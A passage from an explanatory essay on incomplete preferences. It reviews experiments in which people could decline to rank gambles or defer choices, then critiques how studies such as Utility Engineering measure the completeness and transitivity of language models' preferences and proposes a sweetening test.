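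Of these people, 39 per cent left at least one pair unranked, and they did so in about 3 of their 50 comparisons. Unranked pairs made up about 3 per cent of all comparisons in the experiment, slightly less than the 4.5 per cent in which people ranked two different gambles exactly the same.

Participants don't seem to have confused "the same" with "I don't know". When Nielsen and Rigotti offered a gamble against itself, 93 per cent of people called the two the same and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. The gambles people couldn't rank also differed more in their payoffs than the ones they called the same. With 200 new participants, the researchers hid some of the payoffs, and 36 per cent then said they couldn't rank a gamble paying $14 or an unknown sum x against one paying $14 or an unknown sum y. A further check can't separate gaps in preferences from indifference. If a person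 can't rank a gamble against a reference gamble, she should never prefer the reference to an improved version of that gamble. Participants' strict preferences fit this rule 87 per cent of the time for unranked gambles and 89 per cent for tied ones.

Imprecise beliefs explain little of this incompleteness. People who were unsure of the probability of a verb left pairs unranked only slightly more often than people who were sure, 43 per cent against 36. When the researchers told new participants the exact odds, 37 per cent still left pairs unranked. Most of the incompleteness therefore seems to come from unsettled attitudes to risk, which are modelled with a set of utility functions rather than the set of probabilities in Bewley's theory.

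The same people also ranked the same pairs without the option of saying that they didn't know. In 14 per cent of the cases where they had stated a strict preference, they now chose the other gamble. Nearly everyone (95 per cent) did this at least once, and Nielsen and Rigotti count these reversals as gaps that people revealed indirectly. But noise would explain the 14 per cent rate equally well, because a person who picks her preferred gamble 92 per cent of the time will also contradict herself 14 per cent of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti point out that reversals were most common on the questions that other people left unranked, but noisy choosers also make most of their mistakes on closely matched options.

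### Charging people to put off a choice

Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran two laboratory experiments in which people chose from 26 menus, each listing two to five of the same five headsets. One group had to choose from every menu. The other group could instead answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer drew one menu for each person, who then had to choose from it. One person in four won the headset, and a winner who had deferred on that menu paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second.

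Of the 154 people who were free to defer, 35 per cent did so at least once, and those who did deferred on about 12 of the 26 menus. The people who were free to defer chose more consistently, with 71 per cent making choices that contained no cycles, compared with 57 per cent of those who had to choose every time. But people who defer make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. After Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this, the difference fell from 14 percentage points to about 4.

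They also fitted a model in which a person chooses only when one option on the menu beats all the others, and defers otherwise. It explained the choices of 81 per cent of the people who deferred better than a complete ranking did. The comparison favours this model, because a person with a complete ranking would never pay to defer. People also defer for reasons unrelated to comparing options. In the first experiment, some menus held a single headset, and 58 of the 147 people who could defer and had passed a comprehension quiz deferred anyway. The researchers left these people out of the analysis and acknowledge that deferral alone can't identify incomplete preferences.

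In the headset experiments, people who could defer did so as often at the end of the session as at the beginning. Among people who had to choose, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5 per cent with each new menu, to under a third of their starting value by the end of the session. Practice thus made these people behave more as if they had a complete ranking. The sessions were short, and nobody received new information between menus, so the results are little evidence of what months of deliberation would do.

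### Paying for a coin toss

In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) gave people menus that each held a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, both over the same two sums of money. Participants could choose one or leave the choice to a random device. About half chose in a way that doesn't fit complete preferences combined with certainty independence, a weaker form of independence that requires only that mixing two options with the same known lottery leaves the preference between them unchanged.

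The officer's epidemic example shows why choosing the coin toss several times is informative. Suppose a bet pays 10 if an epidemic comes, and she puts the chance between 0.3 and 0.6. A lottery pays 10 with a known chance q. If she values the bet by its lowest expected value, 3, then a coin toss between the two is worth 1.5 + 5q. This lies between 3 and the lottery's value, 10q, so she would toss the coin only when q is exactly 0.3. If her preferences have a gap, she could accept the toss for any q between 0.3 and 0.6.

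A second experiment tested whether people liked the coin toss for its own sake. Among those who used it more than once, half were never willing to pay a small fee for it, which fits Bewley's theory of incomplete preferences, and about a third always were, which fits a taste for randomising. Cettolin and Riedl also found that mistakes, distorted probabilities and intransitive indifference could not explain the pattern.

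Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva let people set the probability of receiving each of two options. When the options were a fixed lottery and an amount of cash, many people randomised for a wide range of cash amounts. Agranov and Ortoleva noted that incomplete preferences could explain this, but so could complete preferences that violate independence.

### Utility Engineering

Language models are easier to measure than people because they can answer the same question many times. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, replying with only "A" or "B". They used 500 described outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They repeated most prompts ten times, swapped the order of the options, and pooled the answers to estimate how likely each model was to choose one outcome over the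 other.

They then gave each outcome x a normally distributed utility with its own mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so that

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The better this model predicted answers it had not seen, the more coherent they judged the preferences to be.

*Utility Engineering* defines completeness in the usual way and mentions preferential gaps as missing links between outcomes. But Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by a proxy, the average confidence with which a model picked one outcome over another. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were more confident. They were also less likely to have cyclic preferences among three outcomes, with the probability falling below 1 per cent in the largest models, and a utility model fitted their choices better. Mazeika and colleagues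 conclude that preferences become more complete and more transitive as models grow.

Part of this is well supported. If each choice between three options is made by tossing a coin, the choices form a cycle a quarter of the time. The officer's choices between A+, A and B form a cycle equally often if she tosses a coin wherever she has a gap. If a model did the same, a cycle rate below 1 per cent would mean that fewer than about 4 per cent of triples contain two or more gaps. The largest models are therefore rarely undecided, at least when they must answer. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the two models tested this way, also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, changed the wording and labels, and placed the questions inside long software logs.

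Confidence is nevertheless a poor proxy for completeness. An agent that is indifferent between all options has complete preferences but would get the lowest possible confidence score, while an agent with gaps in its preferences would get the highest if it settled every gap with a fixed habit. Mazeika and colleagues say that decisiveness alone does not show whether the answers are coherent or arbitrary.

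Their treatment of undecided answers raises a similar problem. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite in a pair, it often chose whichever outcome was labelled "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose "B". The researchers interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference when they have to choose. Counting such answers as an even split improved the fit on held-out pairs, which is good evidence that the models had no preference between those outcomes. But an agent with incomplete preferences could also choose by label, and a statistical model that assigns one utility to each outcome treats every even split as indifference.

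The study's exchange-rate work comes closer to a sweetening test because it varies the amount of each good. The researchers fitted a curve to the utility of N units of each good and calculated how many units of one equal a given amount of another. An agent with a gap in its preferences would have a range of acceptable rates, within which adding a few units wouldn't change its choice. The fitted curves give a single rate whether or not such a range exists, and the researchers dropped goods whose utilities the curve fitted badly. The raw answers near each exchange rate would show whether the choice shifts smoothly or stays the same as the amounts change.

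### Newer measurements

Two studies from 2026 reach different results. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests models on choices between portfolios and computes an index for each of six axioms, mostly from the probabilities that the models assign to their answers. Most models score close to perfect on completeness. On transitivity, Qwen 3 8B scores lowest, at 0.957, while OpenAI's frontier models and Llama 3.1 70B score 1.000.

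Yet models with high completeness don't always treat two identical portfolios alike, so a model can choose firmly even when the options don't differ. By contrast, 93 per cent of Nielsen and Rigotti's participants called identical gambles equal. The models also violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition implied by the logit rule, under which adding a third option should not change the relative odds of choosing the first two. The officer with a gap violates it, because adding A+ to a choice between A and B stops her from choosing A but not B. Many other quirks would also cause violations.

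*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges the assumption that a model's inconsistencies are noise around one ranking. It reports significant violations of strong stochastic transitivity in every model and dataset tested, which no single ranking with the same kind of random noise on every option could explain.

This is a serious objection to reading one utility function into a language model's answers, though it applies less directly to *Utility Engineering*, whose utilities can have different variances. A utility model of that kind can imitate a gap on one side. If B's utility is very noisy and the clinics' utilities are not, A+ will nearly always beat A and yet split evenly with B. But the utility model can't also make a slightly better version of B reliably beat B, so it can't represent an agent that passes the sweetening test on both sides.

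Switching between several rankings is close to what the multi-utility representation describes. If the officer draws a new weight on health for each choice, with every value from 0.3 to 0.7 equally likely, she funds A+ over B 64 per cent of the time, B over A 64 per cent of the time, and A+ over A every time. A logit chooser with the same two 64 per cent splits would fund A+ over A only 76 per cent of the time. By Thornley's behavioural definition, this officer would have some gaps. Someone who takes preferences to be the attitudes behind choices could reply that she always has a complete ranking but keeps changing it. Strong stochastic transitivity can also fail simply because similar options are easier to compare, so the violations don't establish that the models have gaps.

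### A test of the prediction

These measurements give only weak support to the prediction that capable systems lose the gaps in their preferences. Larger models answer more decisively, but the question doesn't let them report a gap, and the trend compares different models rather than following one as it improves. The models in *Utility Engineering* also date from 2024 or earlier. If the trend is real, ordinary training could explain it as well as pressure from avoidable losses could, because these experiments never penalized a model for being undecided. A substantial minority of people also decline to rank some pairs of options when given the chance, despite a lifetime of practice at choosing.

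A direct test would apply two-sided sweetening to models of different sizes from the same family. For each pair of unlike outcomes A and B on which a model splits its answers, the experimenter would find an improvement A+ that the model picks over A 95 per cent of the time, and a matching B+. The experimenter would then offer A+ against B, and B+ against A, in both orders. A noisy model with a complete ranking should choose the improved outcome about 19 times in 20, and a model with a preference gap about 10 times in 20. A fair coin gives 15 or more heads in 20 tosses only 2 per cent of the time, so a modest number of answers per pair would be enough. The prediction that agents are pushed to complete their preferences implies that gaps become rarer and narrower as models become more capable. If split answers became rarer but the remaining ones persisted after sweetening, capable models would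 have fewer gaps but would still have some.

Finding out why gaps close would take a second comparison, between copies of one model. One copy would go through trades in which careless choices across a gap leave it with less. Another would get the same amount of ordinary training on unrelated tasks, and both would then repeat the sweetening questions. If only the first copy's gaps narrowed, avoidable losses would be the likely cause. The experimenter should also check whether that copy had filled its gaps or had learned to refuse any option worse than one it had already turned down. Refusing such options would protect it equally well in the trades but leave its answers to the sweetening questions unchanged.
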